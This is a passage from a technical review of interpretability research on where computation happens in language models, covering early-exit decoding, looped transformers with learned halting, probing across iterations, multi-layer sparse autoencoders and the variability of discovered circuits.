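In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether early exit still works in newer models. At each layer they applied the model's output matrix and compared the resulting scores with the final layer's scores, which a practical method couldn't know in advance. The model exited when the similarity passed a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5 per cent. They used 100 prompts from each dataset.

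| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

On MMLU, Llama2-7B skipped about one and a half of its 32 layers per token, while Llama3-8B skipped about one layer every 17 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception to the decline across generations. Comparing generations also mixes up changes in data, size and design, but Wei and colleagues found a similar trend within single models. As Pythia-12B was trained, its middle layers became less similar to its last one. In Qwen3-4B, the instruction-tuned version approached its final scores at later layers than the base version.

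The form of the intermediate states may have changed, rather than the layer at which the model determines its answer. Wei and colleagues added no trained decoder, and Kaplan found that adding one makes a large difference. Halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B, the output matrix alone gave an acceptable word at most 1.4 per cent of the time. Adding a trained matrix before the output matrix raised the rate to between 61 and 78 per cent, depending on the kind of text. (A word was acceptable if it was among the most likely words that together made up 90 per cent of the full model's probability.) A larger trained network did hardly better, which suggests that the remaining errors came from missing information rather than a poor decoder.

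A strict criterion can also make every model look unsuitable for early exit. *TIDE* (2026) required a similarity of 0.98 and found that all tokens in its calibration text met this only at the last checkpoint before the end. The result was the same for Qwen3 8B, a distilled DeepSeek R1 model and the older GPT-2, so it doesn't indicate an effect of newer training. Early exit can still give useful savings. Kaplan cites speedups of 1.7 to 2.2 times on mathematics and code for *River-LLM* (2026), which requires no training. *FlexEE* (2026) trains intermediate layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and finds that the word the model eventually outputs is often already among a small set of candidates at those layers, though not necessarily ranked first.

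Kaplan's method places one trained decoder halfway through the model and lets the model exit there if the top word's probability passes a threshold. He set the threshold separately for each kind of text so that 90 per cent of the early words were acceptable. Qwen2.5-1.5B could then exit early on 96 per cent of tokens in arithmetic word problems, 22 per cent in English explanations and 8 per cent in Chinese explanations of the same topics. Wei and colleagues report that the type of task makes little difference, but their measure compares whole sets of scores, so two tokens can get the same result even if the right word ranks first for only one of them.

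Three models each solved all 60 arithmetic test problems when they ran in full, but Kaplan found that they solved far fewer with early exit. This happened even though the thresholds were much stricter than the 0.30 that had been enough for the acceptability target in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before Kaplan checked the answers, arithmetic had seemed to be the safest kind of text for early exit.

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
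|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

An answer was about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of them contained the result. Even if all five were wrong, 97.5 per cent of the tokens could still be acceptable. One problem asked for a car's miles per gallon. The model began with a fluent but muddled sentence about dividing one total by another, then gave the miles as 1,000, a figure that wasn't in the problem.

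These failures don't establish that the upper layers do the arithmetic, because a wrong digit could come from the approximate states at earlier tokens or from an earlier wrong word, rather than from exiting too early at that token. A cleaner test would run the full model up to the digit and exit early only there. Kaplan's other results suggest that errors accumulate. When every token in a smaller model exited halfway, the text stayed coherent for a median of only about eight tokens. Retraining the decoder on the model's own faulty text raised the median to nine.

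Early exit can avoid such losses if it is used cautiously. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding* (Valade, 2024) treats the words predicted at an early exit as drafts, which the full model then checks together in one pass.

### From the exit layer to the executing layer

If a model exits after layer 9 and gives the right answer, the state at layer 9 was enough for that decoder to produce that token. The work that the answer required must then have finished by layer 9, unless the decoder did part of it. The work may also have finished earlier, and a default guess such as "the" may have required none.

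Two prompts can exit at different layers even when the model performs the same operation at the same layer for both. Suppose a model looks up a landmark's city at layer 6 for both the Colosseum and the Pantheon. Paris also has a Panthéon, so "Paris" remains a close second to "Rome" for the Pantheon prompt until layer 13. An exit rule based on the gap between the top two words would stop after layer 9 for the Colosseum and layer 13 for the Pantheon. Conversely, if the lookups ran at layers 4 and 9 but the only decoder was at layer 14, both prompts would exit at layer 14.

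When the model runs in full, the layers that a successful early exit would skip can still change the probabilities of other words and add information that the model uses when processing later tokens. Csordás and colleagues found in layer-skipping tests that late layers matter to the prediction of the current token.

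## Models built to vary their own depth

Looped models apply one block of layers several times, so an operation can run at different depths without separate weights for each. The block can do anything on its fifth pass that it can do on its first, if the state it receives has a suitable form. Some looped models also learn when to stop, so the number of passes varies with the input.

*Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, writes the basic design as

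h_0 = P(x)

h_(r+1) = F(h_r), for r = 0, ..., R − 1

y = G(h_R)

P turns the input into a starting state, F is the repeated block, and G produces the prediction. If F has four layers and runs eight times, the model stores four layers of weights but has an effective depth of 32. With strict sharing, F uses the same weights on every iteration. With relaxed sharing, each iteration also has a few weights of its own, so an operation may be tied to a particular iteration. In either case, locating an operation requires both the layer within the block and the iteration.

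### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a way for a network to learn how many steps to take. Recurrent networks, which were the usual models for text before transformers, read a sequence one element at a time and normally update their state once per element. Graves let the network repeat the update with the same weights:

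1. At step n, compute the new state s_n and a halting value between 0 and 1, h_n = σ(W_h · s_n + b_h).
2. Add up the halting values so far, and stop at the first step N where the total reaches 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01.
3. Give each earlier step a weight equal to its halting value, and give step N whatever remains: R = 1 − (h_1 + ... + h_(N−1)).
4. Pass on the weighted average of the states, and average the outputs in the same way.

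With halting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops at the third step.

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Stop? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.2 |

The third value takes the total past 0.99, but only 0.2 of the weight is left. The state that the network passes on is

s = 0.3 · s_1 + 0.5 · s_2 + 0.2 · s_3

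The second state counts most here, although the network stopped at the third. So the stopping step doesn't show where the network finished the answer, and a probe on any one of the three states would read something different from what the network uses. (Graves expected the weight to concentrate on a single step as training converges.)

A network without a time limit tends to use as many steps as it can, so Graves added a penalty to the training loss:

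loss + τ · (N + R)

In the example, N + R is 3.2. If the second halting value rose to 0.7, the network would stop at step 2 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and N + R would fall to 2.7. The researcher has to choose τ, and Graves found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to it.

In one test, networks had to decide whether a list of up to 64 bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to one step were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With penalties of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 per cent. At intermediate penalties, the number of steps the more successful networks took grew roughly in line with the number of bits. When the penalty was too high, the number of steps stayed flat and errors rose with difficulty. Graves suspected that higher penalties made the networks process larger chunks of the list at each step. If so, the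 penalty also affects which computation happens at a given step.

Difficulty did not always predict the number of steps. On a logic task, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logic gate, the easiest case. On Wikipedia text, where extra steps barely improved accuracy, the networks took more steps at spaces, commas and full stops. They took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict, and no amount of computation makes them easier.

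### Repeating a block and skipping one

*Universal Transformers* (2018) applied the method to a transformer that repeats a block, with a separate running total for each token position. When a position's total crosses the threshold, its state stops changing, while the others continue until all have stopped or the model reaches a maximum number of steps. Ideally, according to *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024), the maximum is high enough for complex inputs and the model stops early on simple ones.

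*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) varies depth by letting tokens skip layers. A router scores the tokens, and only the k highest-scoring ones take part in a layer's attention and MLP. The rest bypass the layer unchanged. If k is 2, a token with a score of 0.6 goes through the layer when only one other token scores higher, but skips it when two do. Its route therefore depends on the other tokens as well as on its own difficulty. Since k is fixed in advance, a hard text gets no more total computation than an easy text of the same length.

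Skipping layers doesn't change which layers can perform an operation. If only layer 9 has the weights for looking up a landmark's city, the model can't do that lookup for a token that skips layer 9. A looped model whose block contains those weights can do it on any iteration.

In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) trained models that fall between the ordinary and the looped design. The models have 12 layers with separate weights and about 200 million parameters, and each layer can repeat itself up to three, five or seven times. An operation can then move between iterations of its layer but not to another layer. The layer's output is a weighted average over its iterations, as in Graves's method, but training included no penalty for using more iterations.

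Even so, the early layers learned to put most of the weight on their first iterations, while the later layers relied more on repetition. These figures are averages for each layer, so they don't show whether hard inputs got more iterations than easy ones. Repetition helped most with mathematics. The three-iteration model needed 1.69 bits per byte to encode mathematical text, compared with 2.16 for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and 1.80 for one with 36 layers (lower is better). On common-sense questions, the 36-layer model did best, with 52 per cent correct against 50. This is consistent with facts taking up parameters, because repeating a layer gives the model more chances to use stored facts but no room to store more.

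### Difficulty and the number of iterations

Most tokens don't need a second iteration. In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to work like Ouro, a published looped model, with two iterations per token. After the first iteration, its top prediction was right for 73.1 per cent of tokens. The second iteration corrected the prediction for 8.7 per cent of all tokens and made a correct prediction wrong for 2.1 per cent, which raised accuracy to 79.7 per cent. A rule that ran the second iteration only when the first prediction was wrong would reach 81.8 per cent, but applying it requires knowing the right token in advance. Most of its second iterations would still be wasted, because the extra depth left about two thirds of the wrong predictions wrong.

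Fu and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate this rule. In their 1.7B model, the network sent about 7 per cent of tokens through a second iteration, most often words such as "But" and "So", which can change the direction of an argument. The model averaged 51.3 per cent on nine sets of problems, compared with 47.5 for the ordinary model and 39.9 for one that always iterated twice. But the selective model still scored 49.6 when the researchers made it stop after the first iteration, so more than half of its gain over the ordinary model came from its training rather than the extra depth.

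*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight published looped models. In six of them, the top prediction for 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens was already final after the first iteration. The models changed their top prediction almost equally often on the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH problems, with averages differing by less than 0.08 changes per token. As in ordinary models, an average over whole written solutions could hide a few tokens that need more depth. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, settled more gradually. On plain arithmetic, its top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

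*RecurTrace* (2026) gives the best evidence that a learned stopping rule can match depth to difficulty in a language model. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 50.0 per cent of a set of mathematics questions correctly with one loop, 54.7 with two, 53.6 with eight and 47.5 with 16. A halting head, a small added layer that controls when the model stops looping, used more loops on harder questions and scored 2.2 points higher than the best fixed number of loops for the same amount of computation. The model had to run at least two loops, which kept the head from always stopping after the first.

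### Where learned halting misses the useful depth

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, asked why learned halting often does badly. In the design they studied, a gate computes e_t, the probability of stopping at iteration t if the model hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at t is then

q_t = e_t · (1 − e_1) · ... · (1 − e_(t−1))

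For gate values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the first three probabilities are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.14. The model stops when their running total passes a threshold. During training, the same probabilities also weight the prediction loss ℓ_t at each iteration:

q_1 · ℓ_1 + q_2 · ℓ_2 + ... + q_T · ℓ_T

A further loss term keeps the probabilities close to a chosen distribution. If the gate gives the first iteration a probability of 0.05 on some input, an error there adds very little to the loss, so training does little to improve the block's prediction at that iteration. The gate therefore affects which states yield good predictions.

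To separate these effects, Popescu and colleagues trained other models with the same loss weights for every input. In the most successful version, the weights for the six iterations were about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. These models had no gate, so the researchers used simple signals, such as the gap between the two highest scores, to decide when to stop. The models used a block of four layers to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression. The table shows one model of each kind.

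| Training | Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | None | 100.0% | 6.00 |
| Fixed weights | Gap between top two scores | 100.0% | 1.26 |
| Fixed weights | Small change in the state | 99.5% | 5.80 |
| Learned gate | None | 76.1% | 6.00 |
| Learned gate | Gate | 75.4% | 1.59 |

The gated model did hardly better when it ran all six iterations, so stopping too soon wasn't its main problem. Its gate stopped later on longer expressions, so depth tracked difficulty even though a quarter of the answers were wrong. When the researchers froze each model and trained a new gate on its states, the new gate worked well on the fixed-weight model but didn't improve the gated one. The gap depends on tuning, however. With the same target distribution, the best simple gates reached 95 per cent accuracy in an average of 2.8 iterations, against 1.4 for the fixed-weight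 models, though no gated model reached 98 per cent.

The fixed-weight model's average of 1.26 also means at least 74 per cent of the expressions stopped after one iteration. Many of these must have contained several operations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of how many steps a calculation has.

In published Ouro models, the learned gate is more competitive. Popescu and colleagues compared it with the best simple stopping signal in 12 combinations of model and question set. The simple signal was more accurate in five, used fewer iterations in seven, and had both advantages in three. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) points out that comparisons like this test each method at only one threshold, chosen by some rule on held-out data, and investigates whether a different rule would change the winner.

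Gates can also stop the loop long after the model's top prediction has become final. Olszowiec and colleagues found a delay of 3.2 to 4.1 iterations for Ouro's gates and 16.6 for the gate of another model, LoopUS. Part of the delay may be useful, since the probabilities of other words were still changing. But *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) counted the iterations that tokens actually went through in models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that the halting heads it trained did not produce the compute savings usually assumed.

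Choosing the right iteration matters most when further iterations change the answer. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, turned the middle 12 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into a loop and trained the model to follow rules such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve. Eve passes to Kai." Starting from Ben, the model should reach Max after one iteration, Eve after two and Kai after three. When Shapiro ran more iterations than the question asked for, 93 per cent of the extra states held the correct next person in the chain, and only one of 384 still held the answer. The useful depth equalled the number of steps in the question, but a learned selector failed to find it, and Shapiro leaves this problem open.

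### The iteration at which a step happens

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the result of every step is known. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes, and gives a starting node and a number of hops. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, the answer for four hops from node 3 is node 9. The researchers trained small models from scratch and graded them on the text of the prompts and answers, but never on the intermediate nodes.

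The researchers compared a looped model, which runs a four-layer block eight times, with an ordinary 32-layer model. At one learning rate, the looped model solved the task in all five training runs and the ordinary one in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five. They then trained a separate probe for each hop at each of the 32 layer positions. The table shows the first position where each node on a four-hop walk became readable, in three runs of each model at the lower rate.

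| Model | Run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| | 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| | 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| | 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

The looped models advance through the walk in order, but the answer appears at the end of iteration 4, 5 or 6 depending on the run. The number of hops per iteration also depends on how many iterations the model has. On eight-hop walks, a model with 16 iterations made about one hop per iteration in two of three runs, while a model with four iterations made several per iteration.

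These positions come from probes fitted to thousands of prompts, so they aren't measurements of single inputs, but they do limit how much the inputs can differ. In one 16-iteration model, the best probe for each hop was close to perfect, so nearly every prompt's state held that hop's node in readable form at the same iteration. The hop could still have happened an iteration or two earlier on some prompts, because a node stays readable for about two iterations after its peak.

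Sesodia and colleagues also patched in states from a prompt that had the same links but a different starting node. When they did this after the second iteration, the eight-iteration model gave the other prompt's answer every time in two of three runs. In the third run, it did so only when they patched after the sixth iteration. The patched states determine the answer, but they might already contain more than the current node. In a stricter test, they copied states from a prompt with different links. If each iteration looked up the next link from the current node, the model should have continued from the copied node using the links in its own prompt. It did so more often than chance in only one of five runs, and then in at most 19 per cent of cases.

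*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) compares individual walks and finds that the iteration depends on the input. Its models repeat a two-layer block and are trained only on the final answer. In a model trained with eight loops, the prediction mostly advanced one node per loop on one walk and two on another. At those rates, the fourth node would appear around loop 4 on the first walk and loop 2 on the second. Because these readout positions come from selected walks, they show that the iteration can vary but not how often it does.

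Training can also fix the loop on which a model performs each step. Shapiro first trained a model by grading its state after every loop against the matching step, then trained it on final answers only. After this second stage, 97.7 per cent of the intermediate states on new problems still held the right person for their loop. The model performs the third step on the third loop for almost every input because the earlier training rewarded it for doing so.

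### Reading different iterations with one probe

A probe trained at one iteration will work at another only if the state keeps the same form. Sesodia and colleagues trained a new probe for each position, so their results don't test this directly. The model's own output head is a decoder that stays the same, but it tracked the intermediate nodes in only one run for each number of iterations, while separate probes could read them in most runs. Shapiro could use one decoder on every loop, but had trained the model to make this possible.

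Probes should transfer better between late iterations. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many looped models, each layer of the block approaches its own fixed point, a state that the next iteration reproduces. The state after the block's second layer would then be nearly the same on iterations 10 and 11, so a probe trained on one should work on the other. The same probe could still fail after the third layer, which has a different fixed point.

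The state does not settle in this way in every model. Olszowiec and colleagues found that it settled for 93 to 96 per cent of tokens in Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter base model, but for only 10 to 19 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. They also cite work by Wang and Reid on a Jacobian lens, a decoder fitted by unrolling the loop. The lens broke down at the boundaries between Ouro's iterations and worked across only about two iterations of Huginn. The attention heads that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, in the last layer of each block, were more stable and kept their roles across iterations.

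A probe that transfers perfectly can still give a misleading result if the model has reached a later step of the computation. In Shapiro's model, the same decoder correctly gives "Eve" after the second loop and "Kai" after the third, so using it after the third loop to find the second person in the chain would identify the wrong person.

### Differences from ordinary transformers

In a model that repeats a block of layers, moving an operation to a later iteration is different from moving it to a later layer. Blayney and colleagues found that a repeated block tends to go through stages of processing similar to those of a whole ordinary model, and to repeat them on every iteration. An operation that moves from iteration 2 to iteration 4 may therefore still run at the same layer of the block and in the same stage. An ordinary transformer goes through its stages only once, so moving an operation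 to a later stage would require a second set of weights there.

Looped models are also often trained differently from ordinary ones. Training may score the prediction after every iteration or vary the number of iterations at random, and both encourage the model to have a usable state at many depths. The clearest evidence about intermediate steps comes from Sesodia and colleagues' models, which have at most 26 million parameters and were trained on a single artificial task.

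Their ordinary models can solve that task without advancing steadily through the layers. In the three runs in the table, nearly all the nodes became readable only in the last eight layers. When the researchers also scored the predictions after layers 8, 16 and 24 during training, two of five runs at the higher learning rate solved the task, and the nodes became readable in order between layers 10 and 28. So an ordinary transformer can learn to carry out the same kind of step at many different depths, but in these experiments it did so only when the researchers scored intermediate predictions during training.

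## Whether one feature or circuit changes layer from input to input

In a looped model, the same weights can perform the same computation on any pass. To check whether a computation similarly shifts between layers in an ordinary transformer, researchers can record the layers at which one feature, such as a direction in the residual stream that represents Rome, is active on each token. They can also search for the circuit behind a behaviour on two kinds of prompts and compare the circuits they find.

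### One dictionary for every layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal states down into features, many of which people can interpret. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the state has dimensions, and describes each state as a weighted sum of a few of them. In one common version, an encoder scores every entry in the dictionary, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

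a = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · h_l − b))

h_l ≈ W_dec · a + b

The number a_j is the activation of entry j, and the columns of W_dec are the directions. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so a feature at layer 4 and a feature at layer 10 come from different dictionaries. This makes it hard to tell whether they are the same feature.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on the states from every layer. They treated the state after each layer as a separate training example, so any entry could be active at any layer. Most of their experiments used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main dictionaries had 64 times as many entries as the state had dimensions, with at most 32 active in any one state.

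Features were often active at only one layer on a given token, and that layer could differ from token to token. The researchers had expected a feature that became active at one layer to stay active in later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward.

To measure this, they turned the activations of entry j on token t into a distribution over the n layers:

P(L = l | t, j) = a_j(t, l) / (a_j(t, 1) + ... + a_j(t, n))

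If a feature has an activation of 3 at layer 4, 1 at layer 5 and 0 elsewhere, the distribution puts 75 per cent of the activation on layer 4 and 25 per cent on layer 5. The variance of this distribution measures how widely the feature is spread over the layers. The variance on single tokens has to be compared with the variance over all tokens, as three imaginary features show.

| Feature | Where it is active | Variance within a token | Variance across tokens |
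|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only layer 4 on half its tokens, only layer 10 on the rest | 0 | 9 |
| B | Layers 4 to 10 equally, on every token | 4 | 4 |
| C | Only layer 7, on every token | 0 | 0 |

Feature A's average layer is 7. Its two layers are each 3 away from that average, so the variance is 9, all of it between tokens. Feature B behaves as the researchers had expected, and feature C stays at one layer.

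Lawson and colleagues averaged these variances over all entries and tokens and calculated two ratios. Here J stands for the dictionary entry and T for the token:

spread across tokens = E[Var(L | J)] / Var(L)

spread within a token = E[Var(L | J, T)] / E[Var(L | J)]

In a sample of 10 million tokens, the spread across tokens was between 54 and 88 per cent and broadly increased with model size. It would be 0 if every feature had its own fixed layer, because all the variation in layers would then lie between features. A spread of 100 per cent would mean that knowing the feature revealed nothing about the layer. The spread within a token was only about 1 to 10 per cent, so at least nine tenths of a feature's variation in layer came from differences between tokens.

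These ratios can be converted into layers for a hypothetical 24-layer model whose features are active equally often at every layer. The total variance would be about 48. If the spread across tokens were 80 per cent, the average variance of a feature would be about 38, a standard deviation of about six layers. If 5 per cent of that variance were within a token, the standard deviation on a single token would be about 1.4 layers.

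The results depend partly on the form of the states. As a control, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to convert the states of three Pythia models to a more uniform form before encoding them. They expected this to make features active at more layers. The spread within a token increased, but the spread across tokens fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. The general pattern remained, although a substantial part of the original spread may have come from changes in the states' form between layers.

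The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Larger dictionaries increased the spread across tokens, which suggests that features did not share entries just because the dictionary had too few. But larger dictionaries made features less spread out by two other measures: the entropy of the distribution and the number of layers where an entry was active often enough.

### Why a shared feature need not mean a shared computation

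A dictionary entry is a direction, and different operations can write the same direction. Suppose that an entry for Rome is active at layer 2 when the token is "Rome", and at layer 14 when the model has looked up the city of the Colosseum. The entry's layer varies widely across tokens because the model reads a word in one case and recalls a fact in the other, though neither operation has changed layer. To show that a lookup changes layer, the measurement would have to compare tokens that require the same lookup.

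The same direction can also represent different things at different layers. Lawson and colleagues point out that states at early layers probably encode mainly the current token and its position, while those at later layers can encode more complex properties of the surrounding text. The same direction could therefore stand for "the current word is a city" at layer 3 and "the next word is a city" at layer 20.

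The opposite error is also possible. If a model represents Rome by one direction at layer 4 and another at layer 10, the dictionary may learn two entries, each with a fixed layer. The researchers looked for such duplicates by comparing the directions of every pair of entries. In an artificial dictionary with noisy copies of each entry, many pairs had a similarity of about 0.5. The real dictionaries had few such pairs. This makes near-copies an unlikely explanation, but the test can't detect two entries that represent the same thing by quite different directions.

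The limit of 32 active entries could also explain why features seem to last for only one layer. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the autoencoder rescales every state to the same size before encoding it. If the part of the stream that represents Rome stays constant, it makes up a smaller share of each later state and can drop out of the top 32. The dictionary feature then becomes inactive, although later layers can still read the representation of Rome from the stream.

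This is good evidence that the layer where a feature can be read varies with the input. It doesn't identify the layer whose weights produced the feature. It also doesn't identify the layer at which the feature has a causal effect, because the researchers didn't change the features on particular tokens to see what depended on them.

### Circuits that fail on other versions of a task

Circuits give more direct evidence about the computation, because researchers find them by intervening on a model's components or estimating the effect of doing so. A circuit's nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the connections between them. A search method scores the edges and keeps the important ones. To test the circuit, researchers leave it intact and replace the signals on all other edges, often with those from a prompt that calls for a different answer.

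Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question the usual practice of finding one circuit for a whole task. They measured how faithful a circuit is with

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, and "empty" means that the signals on all edges have been replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, then f is 0.8.

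The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the wording or the kind of names in the prompts. One task, indirect object identification, requires the model to complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Another, entity binding, lists objects in labelled boxes and asks what a particular box contains. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5 per cent of the model's edges, and another 200 prompts to test it.

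They then tested each circuit on variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
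| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs (32 per cent), but 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded (63 per cent). Rai and colleagues note that a pair where only one circuit transfers doesn't require two separate mechanisms. The mechanism for a sentence with three people might include everything needed for a sentence with two. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms.

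In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Faithfulness and the overlap between circuits both fell as the positions grew further apart. The measure of overlap was the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

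A high faithfulness score for a whole task does not rule out such differences. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of addition and entity binding prompts, the search on Llama returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Pooling prompts could also hide a difference in layers.

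*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) avoided this averaging by finding a circuit for every prompt. It took 1,000 prompts from a single task, written in several templates, and compared their circuits in pairs. One task was subject-verb agreement, which tests whether a model continues "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

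Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can write the same task in countless ways. They also tested models trained with most of their weights set to zero, a method that produces smaller circuits. In the sparser models, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore have reused the same components for several purposes without developing one method for each task.

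### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that different edges mean different mechanisms. The researchers used a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The rule stayed the same while the researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens.

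They used four frequency bands and a control set with words drawn according to their natural frequencies. For each of these five conditions, they made three sets of prompts, and they searched for a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one by one, replacing the signal on each edge with the signal from a prompt without the repetition. If the output changes by less than a threshold, it removes the edge permanently.

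In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of only 0.366, but new prompts from the same band changed the circuits almost as much. The low overlap therefore doesn't by itself show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Benefit of band-specific edges to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
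| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The last column comes from a transfer test. The researchers started with the edges all five conditions shared, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the condition the extra edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, which is 97 per cent as much. If the extra edges had been specialised for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

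Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' performance. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that appeared in all five kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

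Circuits still did slightly better on their original condition, by about 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals on the other edges with zero, but the larger models then got almost no answers right, so the test could hardly have detected it. Results for subject-verb agreement were similar to those for copying. Circuits for nouns of different frequencies again worked almost equally well on one another's prompts, and only one of five models showed a clear advantage for the original frequency band.

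In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the state at the last token from a run on one band into a run on another, using the layer where patching worked best. In models above 70 million parameters, the output then switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. But in three of the five models, that layer was the last one. A patch that late copies the finished answer whichever mechanism produced it, so the result is weak evidence about the mechanism in those models.

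The researchers also checked that their transfer test could detect a real difference. They trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt indicating which one applied. The model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing the attention heads from the upper three layers impaired copying but not answering from the table, while removing the MLPs from the same layers had the opposite effect.

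In these six models, circuits found on different prompts for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211 on average, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that differ this much.

### Telling a new mechanism from an artefact of the search

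Searches can return different circuits for the same mechanism because a model often has more than one way to produce an answer. Suppose a head in layer 6 and a head in layer 9 are both active on every prompt, and each can copy a word without the other. The search tests the layer 9 head first, and removes a head if cutting it off changes the output by less than 0.001. On one set of prompts, cutting off the layer 9 head changes the output by 0.0009, so the search removes it and then has to keep the layer 6 head. On another set, the change is 0.0011, so the search keeps the layer 9 head and can remove the layer 6 head.

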